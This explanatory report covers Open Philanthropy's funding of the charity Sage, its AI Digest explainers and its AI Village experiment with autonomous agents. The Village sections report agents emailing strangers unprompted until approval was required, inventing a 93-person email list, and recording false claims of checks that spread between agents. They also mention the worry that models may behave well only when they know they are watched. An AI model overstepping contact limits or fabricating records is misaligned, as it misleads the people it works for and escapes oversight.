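# Open Philanthropy's funding for Sage and its AI Digest explainers

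## What did Open Philanthropy fund at Sage, and how much did it give?

Sage is a small American charity that builds websites and software to help people think about the future. In 2024, Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants to Sage totaling $1,107,275. Of that, $550,000 was for AI Digest, Sage's site of free interactive pages about what artificial intelligence can do. Most of Sage's money that year seems to have come from Open Philanthropy.

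### The charity and the funder

Eli Lifland and Misha Yagudin, who run the forecasting group Samotsvety, helped found Sage in 2022, and Aaron Ho was its first engineer. All three now sit on its board. Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, left a doctorate in human-computer interaction to work there and is named in some of its documents as Adam Binks. By June 2025 two other people worked on AI Digest with him, according to AI Digest's funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor, built explainers and led the AI Village. Shoshannah Tekofsky, a data scientist, ran outreach and wrote.

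Sage started by making forecasting tools and still makes them. Fatebook lets people record predictions and later check how accurate they were. Quantified Intuitions is a set of exercises in putting sensible probabilities on uncertain guesses. Sage launched AI Digest in October 2023 and had published ten explainers and demos there by June 2025. An explainer is a short interactive web page that teaches one point about AI, often with real model outputs for the reader to explore. AI Digest's stated purpose is to keep policymakers and the public well informed.

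Some of this work concerns AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a computer and an email account, that works through many steps towards a goal on its own, using the result of each action to choose the next. An ordinary chatbot answers a message and then waits for another. In April 2025, Sage opened the AI Village, a continuing public experiment with a group of agents. For the first season, Sage gave four agents a computer each and a shared group chat, and told them to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

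Open Philanthropy is a much larger organisation than Sage. It has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, biosecurity and AI safety, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It was still sending its newsletter under the name Open Philanthropy on 6 November (Open Philanthropy, 2025), but the Waterloo announcement, published in December, uses its new name, Coefficient Giving. Because the organisation advises donors, it uses the word "recommending" when it announces a grant. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which lists Sage awards on its own site.

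### The three awards

The grant for AI Digest dates from May 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI Explainers*. Open Philanthropy said it was for creating public explainers and demos about AI capabilities and their effects, and filed it under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

Sage received another $550,000 in 2024, which Open Philanthropy recommended through its forecasting programme to develop and maintain forecasting software "like Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions". The two grants that year total $1.1 million, of which only $550,000 was for AI Digest.

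In November 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a much smaller sum, a $7,275 contract for a set of forecasting questions about AI progress in 2025. The contract also came from the forecasting programme, according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, though Sage published its first analysis of the answers through AI Digest's newsletter. An earlier version of that entry named Lifland as leader of the question writing.

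Open Philanthropy published very little about why it made these awards. The public entry for the explainer grant is two sentences long and includes no reasoning, measure of success or duration. The entry for the forecasting software is just as bare. Short entries are normal for this funder, but some include more detail. When Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 for AI Risk Explorer, a website with information on AI risk scenarios, it stated a two-year term and an aim of improving AI policy decisions by giving policymakers and researchers better information. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Sage has published a target of that kind for AI Digest, so outsiders can't check the project against one.

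The entry for the explainer grant does not mention the AI Village either. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed the idea to Sage in August 2024, three months after the award, according to his *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). So Open Philanthropy did not choose to fund the Village in May 2024, but some of its money probably helped to build it. Sage treats the Village as part of AI Digest, the same staff worked on both, and a live demonstration of AI agents fits within "explainers and demos".

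### What the grants did to Sage's finances

The awards were very large for a charity of Sage's size. Sage's 2023 tax return, republished by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, shows no contributions that year. Sage took in $3,975, mostly interest, and spent $230,053, so its cash fell from $493,694 to $267,616. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted a little over a year.

In 2024 spending tripled to $698,647, and Sage still ended the year with $807,802 in the bank, according to the next return on Siviq. The headline figure for contributions in that return, $1,496,441, is almost certainly too high. Whoever prepared it marked it as Sage's first return, entered no opening balance, and apparently counted the $267,616 already in the bank as new money. Without that sum, contributions come to $1,228,825, and the accounts then balance to the dollar:

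- $1,228,825 in contributions, $4,608 in interest and $5,400 in earned income make $1,238,833.
- Subtracting the $698,647 that Sage spent leaves a surplus of $540,186.
- Adding that surplus to the $267,616 from the year before gives $807,802.

The public copy of the return omits donors' names. If Open Philanthropy paid both $550,000 grants in full during 2024, they made up about 90% of the contributions Sage received that year.

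It is harder to trace how Sage spent the explainer money. The return reports $398,637 of programme spending without dividing it between AI Digest and the forecasting tools. Wages and payroll taxes came to $302,513. The return also lists $215,866 for legal fees, up from $15,288 the year before, and $98,000 for outgoing grants, without explaining either. Those labels may be unreliable, given the mistake over the opening balance.

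### The 2025 appeal

By the following spring Sage was looking for money again. On 31 May 2025 it had enough to operate for nine months, until about February 2026, and it wanted always to have at least a year's worth. In June it appealed for funds on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and set out three possible budgets for AI Digest for the twelve months from May 2025.

| | Continuation | Growth | Ambitious growth |
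|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $0.8 million | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Staff, in full-time posts | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| Marketing | $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Running the AI models | $50,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Gap if Open Philanthropy gave $800,000 | none | $580,000 | $1.38 million |
| Gap if Open Philanthropy gave $600,000 | $80,000 | $780,000 | $1.58 million |

With the lowest budget, Sage would have kept its existing team and produced a new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks. With the middle budget, which Sage said it strongly preferred, it would have hired two more researchers or engineers and aimed for one or two major releases a month. The highest budget was for a team that could explain events quickly during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own development. Sage doubted it could hire that fast because it had struggled to recruit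 in 2024. None of the three budgets covered running the AI Village around the clock, which Sage priced at another $500,000 a year.

The gaps in the table are based on a possible Open Philanthropy grant of $600,000 to $800,000. Open Philanthropy's grant investigator had indicated sympathy for funding AI Digest either at the Continuation level or $100,000 to $200,000 below it. Sage called this signal tentative and expected to know more in late June. Sage also counted a $20,000 advance it had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 it expected from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. Together, these sources would leave Sage up to $80,000 short of the Continuation budget and $580,000 to $780,000 short of the Growth budget.

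The funding gap compares a full year's budget with new money only and leaves out what Sage already had, so it did not mean that AI Digest was about to close. At the Continuation rate of about $67,000 a month, nine months of runway is roughly $600,000. The appeal was therefore mostly to rebuild a reserve and pay for growth. Sage still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which accounted for at least three-quarters of the money in even the smallest budget.

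### The other donors

Several other donors did come forward in 2025, with smaller amounts.

| Donor | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $170,000 | Recommended; includes the $20,000 advance |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | $100,000 | Announced by the donor |
| Four Manifund regrantors | about $97,000 | Given between June and December 2025 |
| Erik Jenner | $25,000 | Reported by the donor |
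| Foresight Institute | $100,000 | Expected by Sage; no public confirmation of payment |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators advises a donor, in this case Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024 it gave Sage a $10,000 advance but nothing in the main round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for Sage's general support, which Sage could spend on AI Digest, forecasting or rent. The fund deducts advances from its final awards, so the $170,000 includes the $20,000 that Sage had already counted. All of the money came from the three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom" track, and the other two tracks allocated nothing. This counts less against Sage than it might seem to, because the fund deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is keen on over projects that everybody mildly likes. The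 fund also warns that some recommendations may never become grants.

Manifund gives certain people it calls regrantors a budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists four who supported AI Digest: Joel Becker gave about $72,000 in several instalments, Thomas Larsen and Austin Chen gave $10,000 each, and Neel Nanda gave $5,000. Becker asked Sage to set aside his first instalment for the AI Village, though he didn't make this a legal condition, and he was less enthusiastic about the explainers.

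Kokotajlo's $100,000 was also for the Village, and went directly to Sage to avoid Manifund's fees. Kokotajlo expected the money to increase the agents' running time from two hours a day to about eight. Jenner also gave outside Manifund, and cited reasons similar to Kokotajlo's and Becker's. So much of the private money that arrived in 2025 was for a project that did not exist when Open Philanthropy made its grant. Some of the donors were also close to Sage. Kokotajlo had suggested the Village and advised Sage on it, and Becker disclosed a friendship with Lifland and Yagudin.

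Without the Foresight Institute's unconfirmed $100,000, these gifts total about $392,000, roughly half of the Continuation budget. It is not publicly known whether Open Philanthropy supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy (under either name) and Good Ventures do not appear to have published a page on any award to Sage after November 2024. This is weak evidence that there was no such award, because Good Ventures notes that contractor agreements usually do not get a page. Sage's 2025 tax return does not seem to be public yet, and it would probably show only a total, with the donors' names withheld again.

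Sage's project was still running after February 2026, when Sage had said its money would run out. In April, one of the Village's agents, posting as claude sonnet 4 6 bot, was collecting donations for Doctors Without Borders to mark the project's first anniversary. This doesn't show that Open Philanthropy renewed its grant, because at the Continuation rate, the other donors' money would have kept AI Digest going for more than five months past February without new funding.

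## How do AI Digest's explainers try to inform the public and policymakers, and whom do they reach?

Sage writes its explainers mainly for people already interested in AI, and hopes that what they learn will eventually improve what governments and AI companies do. Sage says British civil servants and students on AI policy courses use the explainers. Nobody appears to have tested whether the explainers make readers' beliefs more accurate.

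### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work should lead to the results it wants. AI Digest's June 2025 funding appeal includes one, which goes roughly like this:

1. Sage builds an audience among educated people with an interest in AI, and among policy professionals in government and at think tanks.
2. The explainers give those readers a better understanding of what AI can do and how fast it is improving.
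3. Readers' opinions and advocacy, along with the news media and expert opinion, influence governments, especially the US government.
4. Governments make better decisions about AI.

Sage also hoped that if enough people found the explainers interesting, some policymakers and people at AI companies would come across them directly. Those at AI companies might then change how their companies behave without waiting for a government to act. Sage was more excited about influencing governments than companies, though it wasn't confident about this.

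Sage wants to improve policymakers' decisions but doesn't write mainly for them, partly because its staff had no particular expertise in policy. Advisers had also told Sage that it would influence policy more in the long run by reaching a broader audience, and that Twitter was one of the best ways to reach many policymakers. Sage said it would most likely change this approach if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally in Washington. Influencing policy indirectly adds steps between an explainer and a decision, which makes it harder to tell whether Sage had any effect.

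Sage's longer-term aim was to be a trusted, widely followed source during an intelligence explosion. Building an audience and a reputation takes time, so the current explainers are partly preparation. If Sage is right, a subscriber gained in 2025 could matter later even if nothing they read that year affected a decision.

### How Sage designs an explainer

Sage has four design principles:

- **Viscerality:** show rather than tell, preferably by letting readers explore real model outputs.
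- **Informativeness:** leave readers with accurate lessons that help them predict what AI will do next.
- **Importance:** choose the capabilities likely to matter most, such as speeding up AI research, acting independently and deceiving people.
- **Immediacy:** put as much of the value as possible at the start, and keep it short.

AI Digest's *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) lets readers choose a type of question and compare answers from four OpenAI models released between 2019 and 2023. In the opening example, GPT-4 answers correctly, while GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 do not. It also gives the models' costs, from about $4,600 for GPT-2 to about $50 million for GPT-4. It then makes a similar comparison using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to show that models usually improve smoothly as developers spend more on them.

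The explainer next shows how AI progress surprised forecasters. In 2021, forecasters in a tournament expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023, but the actual scores were about 50% and 70%. To illustrate the dangers of AI, Sage connected GPT-4 to a computer, and readers can follow it as it downloads the code of a rock-paper-scissors game and finds a flaw that lets it win every time. Sage told readers that it had cherry-picked this success and that agents were still unreliable.

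That was a fair description in 2023 but is badly out of date now. In June 2025 Sage called this its most popular explainer and planned to overhaul it so it would keep up with new models. Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, also wanted an improved version, but Sage does not appear to have announced one.

There is less public information about the agent demo, which Sage made for people who only know chatbots. According to *The AI Digest*, a listing in a directory of AI tools, visitors can explore examples of agents sending emails and shopping online. Other explainers cover more abstract subjects. *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* (Miller and Rajakumar, 2024) discusses how well language models can reason about themselves, their situation and their limitations. Miller and Rajakumar make clear that "self-aware" doesn't mean conscious here.

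### The time-horizon explainer

AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* presents research by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

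People often misread this number. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working, and an agent with a two-hour horizon will usually finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The agent also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

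The explainer presents the findings as a short scrolling page. In 2022, ChatGPT could do coding tasks that take a person 30 seconds. By March 2026, when Sage last updated the page, agents could do tasks that take over fourteen hours. According to the page, the length of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every seven months, a figure from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and doubled every four months in 2024 and 2025. The page ends with the possibility that AI could speed up AI research and make this growth even faster.

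This introduction is quick and clear, but its immediacy makes it less accurate. The opening lines omit that agents succeed at tasks of this length only about half the time, which appears further down. Sage also left old dates on the page when updating it. The page still gives 2027 for eight-hour tasks, although agents had already passed that point, and 2029 for tasks that take a working month of 167 hours. If the horizon was fourteen hours in March 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in about April 2028.

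The fourteen-hour figure was uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and the best models could already do most of the others. METR had corrected an error in its calculations two days before Cotra published.

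By May, METR was warning that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

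There is also a statistical problem with reading the trend as steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So one doubling of the time horizon can represent much more improvement than another.

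Apart from this update, most of Sage's recent publishing has been about the AI Village. By November 2026, the Village was the subject of almost every item in AI Digest's list of latest updates, though the site lists explainers separately and there may be new ones that the updates list omits. But Sage said in June 2025 that the Village would take up most of Miller's time for some months, and that Sage needed more staff to carry out its other ideas, including an explainer on whether the reasoning that models write out reflects how they reach their answers.

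### The AI 2025 forecasting survey

Sage also tried to get people to make their own predictions through a survey it ran with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Open Philanthropy supported the question writing with a small contract. Respondents predicted scores on five benchmarks, changes in four of OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and the level of public concern about technology. Each question came with background on the measure and its latest results, so people could learn about the subject as they answered.

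Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) counted 421 survey respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Sage had recruited them through Twitter, its mailing list and personal networks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. This is some evidence that AI Digest's most engaged followers already knew about AI and worried about it, though people like that may be more likely to fill in a long survey.

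| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
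| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close, but the median forecast for revenue was only about half the real figure. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

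Some of the errors may have come from the survey itself. Sage told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Its revenue baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that a current baseline would have raised typical forecasts to at most $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains only part of the gap.

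The results on OpenAI's risk ratings are less clear. Respondents correctly thought that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would probably rise. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and Epoch AI judged that it did. But Binksmith and colleagues had written in May 2025 that they would not be able to settle the question, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. OpenAI also dropped its category for persuasion, so that question has no answer.

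The low level of public concern matters for Sage's theory of change, which relies partly on public opinion to influence governments. The survey measures concern crudely, since people can worry about AI without naming technology as the country's biggest problem. It also can't show whether the explainers work, because it didn't compare people who had read them with people who hadn't. Sage's partners continued the exercise, and in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project invited people to take a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026.

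### Who uses the explainers

Most of the evidence of reach comes from Sage's June 2025 appeal, which was trying to persuade donors to give. Sage reported these uses by people in or near government:

- The UK civil service used the agent demo and *How fast is AI improving?* in its training materials on frontier AI.
- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, showed congressional staffers a video of Sage demonstrating the AI Village.
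- BlueDot's AI safety courses, Kira's bootcamps for EU policymakers and Arcadia Impact's AI governance course used Sage's resources, and Emerging Tech Policy put them on its AI policy reading list.
- A senior White House adviser on AI followed AI Digest on Twitter.

Sage also had about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers. Its Twitter posts had received 1.6 million impressions in a year, mostly after it released the AI Village and the time-horizon explainer. An impression means that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the posts could have reached far fewer than 1.6 million people, many of whom may not have read them. Sage's Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months. Its Reddit posts had about a million views, which Sage thought were much less likely to come from influential readers.

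The civil service training is the strongest evidence on the list, because officials chose the material to teach other officials. But Sage didn't say how many people took the training, and the civil service doesn't seem to have confirmed it publicly. A Twitter follow is much weaker evidence. AI Digest's home page now lists the UK's technology department, the US Department of Energy and OpenAI among the places where its readers work, but there could be only one reader at each. Sage does not appear to have published newer audience figures.

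### Why Sage collects anecdotes

Sage gives little weight to page views, which count every visitor equally. It publishes its work free online and can't easily see who uses it or why, and it expects the most valuable uses to be brief and hard to detect. It gave the hypothetical example of a White House aide who mentions one of its charts in a conversation about AI progress, changing a top official's view and later an important decision.

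Sage planned to look for anecdotes about people using or endorsing its work and give more weight to the important ones. It would also track general signs of quality and reach. Sage described its thinking as early and uncertain, and asked for feedback.

Relying on anecdotes makes sense for an organisation that cares about a few influential readers, but they are weak evidence of impact. People who found an explainer useful are more likely to write to Sage than people who found it confusing or misleading, and Sage decides which stories are important. Some of the anecdotes are available only to potential donors. Even a true story about an official using a chart doesn't show that the official's beliefs became more accurate, or that a decision would have been different without the chart.

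Sage could test the first of these fairly cheaply, since it already makes forecasting tools. It could ask some visitors to make forecasts before reading an explainer and others afterwards, then compare both groups' forecasts with what happened. It doesn't appear to have published a test like this.

### Should Sage be persuading people instead?

In 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who reported considerable experience of pitching to policymakers questioned Sage's whole approach. The comment was about the AI Village, but much of the objection applies to the explainers too. The commenter argued that plenty of impressive demonstrations already existed and that policymakers might not connect harmless-looking ones to serious risks. Given three minutes to make the case for AI safety, the commenter would show frightening examples instead. In the commenter's view, a shortage of meetings, cold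 emails and advocacy was holding this work back, and more experiments or papers wouldn't fix that.

Sage replied that AI Digest was not an advocacy project. It wanted to help people understand AI's capabilities better and form their own views, and it thought at least some groups should do so without pushing for particular actions. Sage supported advocacy by others but worried about its effect on how carefully people reason. It added that advocates could use its examples in their own presentations. The commenter was unconvinced, and replied that a short pitch has no room to balance every argument and that the other side was already trying to win.

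Sage's explainers aren't completely neutral, because Sage chooses subjects it thinks people must understand for AI to go well. Much of *How fast is AI improving?* is about dangers, and it ends with proposals for regulation and safety research. But a reader can accept its account of AI progress and still oppose those proposals. Sage also admits that it cherry-picked the hacking example, which someone writing only to persuade would be unlikely to do.

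The commenter's claim about the shortage of meetings is more convincing, because it comes from direct experience and Sage admits that it has little expertise in policy. But that isn't enough reason for Sage's small team to take up lobbying, which it has no particular skill at. For the panel for congressional staffers, an advocacy group got the audience and Sage provided something to show them, which seems a reasonable division of labour.

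## What is the AI Village, and what has been learned from it?

The AI Village, Sage's public experiment with AI agents, grew from four agents in April 2025 to 27 by late summer 2026. The agents have become much better at producing work without help, but they still often fail to notice when their work is wrong or unwanted. Sage normally runs each goal once and has no comparison group, so the Village can show that agents can do something, but not how often they would do it or why.

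### How the agents work

The agents run on ordinary models, such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Besides the shared group chat, Sage gives each agent a Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The agents can install programs and publish websites, but after they sent unsolicited emails, Sage began requiring them to get its approval before contacting strangers.

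An agent takes one action at a time, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*:

1. The agent receives a prompt containing Sage's description of its situation and tools, its goal, its memory file, recent chat messages and its own latest actions.
2. It chooses an action, such as clicking on a point on the screen, typing some text or sending a chat message.
3. Sage's server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the agent a new prompt that includes it.

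A model can only work with a limited amount of text and images at once, so after 40 actions Sage asks the agent to write down what to remember. The server adds this note to the agent's memory file, and the agent starts a new session with the updated file but without the details of the old session. When the file gets too long, the agent has to shorten it. The file carries over from one goal to the next.

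Sage usually sets a new goal each Monday and sends one to four more messages during the week. Until August 2025, anyone watching could also write in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers once newer models could manage alone. Results from before then partly reflect help from the audience.

### The memory problem

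Christine Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer for the magazine *Asterisk*. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes two ways the agents' memories fail. The simpler one is forgetting. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that drops its Twitter account from its memory and never tweets again.

The other problem is harder to spot. Suppose an agent skims part of a document and notes that it checked the document thoroughly. During that session, it can still look back at its actions and find the mistake. After it condenses its memory, only the claim remains, and in the next session it treats the claim as fact. It may then tell the other agents, who record the claim in their own memories and plan around it. Several agents now seem to agree that the document is fine, but they are all relying on the same hasty check.

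Sage found a case where an agent changed a memory while condensing it. During a 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were repeating themselves, and it made a note to avoid certain threads. When it later shortened its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

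An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. In June 2026 Sage asked the other agents to help. They got it to run basic network tests, and it withdrew the claim that afternoon, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026). So other agents can correct a false memory as well as spread one, though here they did so at Sage's request. It isn't clear how much of the problem came from condensing memories and how much from the model itself, but small distortions had many chances to build up. AI Digest's page of running totals, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists 358,414 computer actions by this one agent. At one summary every 40 actions, that would be about 9,000 summaries.

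Writing more down hasn't solved the problem. The agents produce onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned but rarely return to them, and they end up learning the same lessons again. Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms, but many of the memories in it were distorted or missing. Sage also gave the agents a tool for searching the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that they still didn't use that history routinely. Kozobarich compares this with *TerraLingua* (2026), a study in which AI agents in a simulated world could leave written records for others. In that study, information lasted better when later agents read and reworked the records.

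### How the Village has grown

Sage increased the Village's running time from two hours each weekday to three in July 2025 and four in October, according to AI Digest's timeline. By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents, and the models and computers cost about $10,000 a month. Sage usually split the agents between two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

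The Village then grew quickly over the summer. According to the AI Village blog, soon after 26 August there were 27 agents, each a different model, and another 11 in a side Village where people can join in. Kozobarich reports that the 27 agents run for eight hours a day. That is 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight at the start.

By November, Sage had published several more reports on the agents, held a hackathon using Village data and announced grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing it, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. Sage has good reason to want outside help, since the agents produce far more material than its staff can read. Sage does not appear to have published a newer count of the agents.

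### What the agents have done

The agents spent 38 days on their first goal, the charity fundraiser, and raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium. Most of the money came from people watching them.

Sage repeated the exercise in 2026 with much newer models and a similar number of hours, but without viewers in the chat. The agents raised only $510, for Doctors Without Borders. They made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, then did most of their advertising to other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Sage blames the lower total mainly on a smaller human audience and says the newer models are obviously more capable. That is probably right, but the agents also made a basic mistake by advertising to other agents, which had no money to donate.

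The second major goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park for *Resonance*, an interactive science fiction story. The agents wrote it, made the website, slides and sign-up form, and recruited a human host, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. They used a park because they didn't get a venue in time. Earlier, they had invented an email list of 93 people.

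In February 2026 Sage told the agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They used public complaint data to choose one park in New York and one in San Francisco, and got 13 volunteer sign-ups within five days. They also published the wrong address for the New York park, which would have sent people to a different park three miles away. One agent noticed the error on the fourth day, and the others helped correct dozens of files.

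The agents' formal requests for human helpers got no replies. Volunteers found the project through its articles and social media. One of them promoted it on Tumblr, signed up a group of four and, without being asked, cleaned a park in Philadelphia, which was the project's first clean-up. These details come from AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, an AI-written summary. It ends on the Friday before the main event, so it doesn't give the turnout.

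The newer agents recruited the 13 volunteers in 20 hours of running time, compared with 48 hours for the San Francisco event. But sign-ups are easier to get than attendees, there were more agents by 2026, and people still did the physical work and much of the promotion.

Another goal failed completely. In September 2025, the agents spent two weeks on an experiment about how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never included the personalities they were supposed to compare.

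### Kokotajlo's case for a bigger Village

Kokotajlo said he was a bit biased towards the Village because it was largely his idea. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he made a "wild guess" that people funding AI safety should spend $4 million a year on it.

Kokotajlo's first argument is scientific. In most AI tests, a researcher has already divided the work into clear tasks, but agents in the Village have to decide what a vague goal requires and which parts they can manage. They can also recruit people to help, which most tests don't allow. Kokotajlo believed this would reveal abilities and bad habits that nobody had thought to test for, such as models knowingly breaking their developers' rules. He compared the Village to lining up pictures that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt, which conveys progress better than a list of scores.

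His second argument is that the Village makes AI concrete for the public. According to Tekofsky at Sage, people with no particular interest in AI mostly said watching the agents finally made AI feel real. Kokotajlo expected the Village to go viral repeatedly as the agents improved.

The second argument looks weaker now, because Sage says AI agents have become less novel. Kokotajlo also wrote a fictional timeline in which, by early 2026, the agents organise events as easily as competent people do and attract donations at a six-figure annual rate. The real agents raised $510 that spring. But he set the story in the world of *AI 2027*, where AI advances quickly, so it wasn't a straightforward forecast.

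Sage has provided much of the running time Kokotajlo wanted. He hoped for at least four agents working continuously, or 672 hours of agent time a week. If the 27 agents work eight hours every weekday, they total 1,080 hours a week.

### Objections to the pitch

Kokotajlo thought the most serious risk was that the Village would help AI companies, because developers could fix agents' weaknesses sooner if Sage showed where they fail. But he said METR and other groups that test AI create the same risk, and that their work is probably still worth doing. A commenter disagreed, arguing that tests of AI capabilities tend to do harm if developers can use them as targets. The commenter also worried that people who cared less about safety would copy a successful Village.

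Kokotajlo admitted that he was taking a leap of faith. He mainly hoped that people outside the companies would understand what was happening and demand a slower, more accountable approach. He asked whether his critics thought he should suppress information about AI instead. The answer was that sharing information is different from building a test that companies can run repeatedly to improve their models, though it wasn't clear that the existing Village was such a test.

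It probably isn't, because most of its goals have no automatic score and nobody can exactly repeat a week on the open internet. Sage has made transcripts of over a year of agent activity available to researchers. Developers may get more from these, but they presumably have plenty of records from their own agents.

Kokotajlo himself raised another objection, that people may find the agents adorable. Some might then feel comfortable putting much more powerful AIs in charge, and companies could train their models to exploit that affection. He accepted that some people would react this way but thought it was better overall for the public to see what agents were like. He was less worried about adding to the hype around AI, because the companies already had plenty of it.

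Another commenter thought $4 million was too much for "essentially a good capabilities benchmark" and would rather have given it to LessWrong or to tests of AI alignment (whether an AI's aims and behaviour are what people want). Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a community that spends about $100 million a year, so the Village would get about 4%. He would personally consider giving to other projects once the Village had about $400,000 a year for computing.

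He also argued that the suggested alignment tests don't help with the hardest problem, which is telling whether a capable AI behaves well because it has good values or because it knows it is being tested. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the Village, where the agents' prompts describe the Village and so give them good reason to think people are watching.

### Is it science or communication?

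Sage raised money for the Village as part of AI Digest, and therefore as a way to inform people. Joel Becker, one of its Manifund donors, commented on AI Digest's funding appeal that the Village was one of the most interesting scientific projects in AI. He suspected that Sage and other funders were not ambitious enough about it because they saw it mainly as communication.

Becker also said the Village was not doing a great job at science yet. The effective sample was tiny, and he didn't know how far to trust the set-up, since a model might fail because Sage had given it poor tools or instructions.

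Sage has since looked into the first problem by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which used a version of Anthropic's Claude Code software instead of the Village's own. Over four months, Sage noticed no major difference between the two. This is reassuring, but the comparison was informal and covered only one pair of agents, and specialised software would probably do better on particular tasks.

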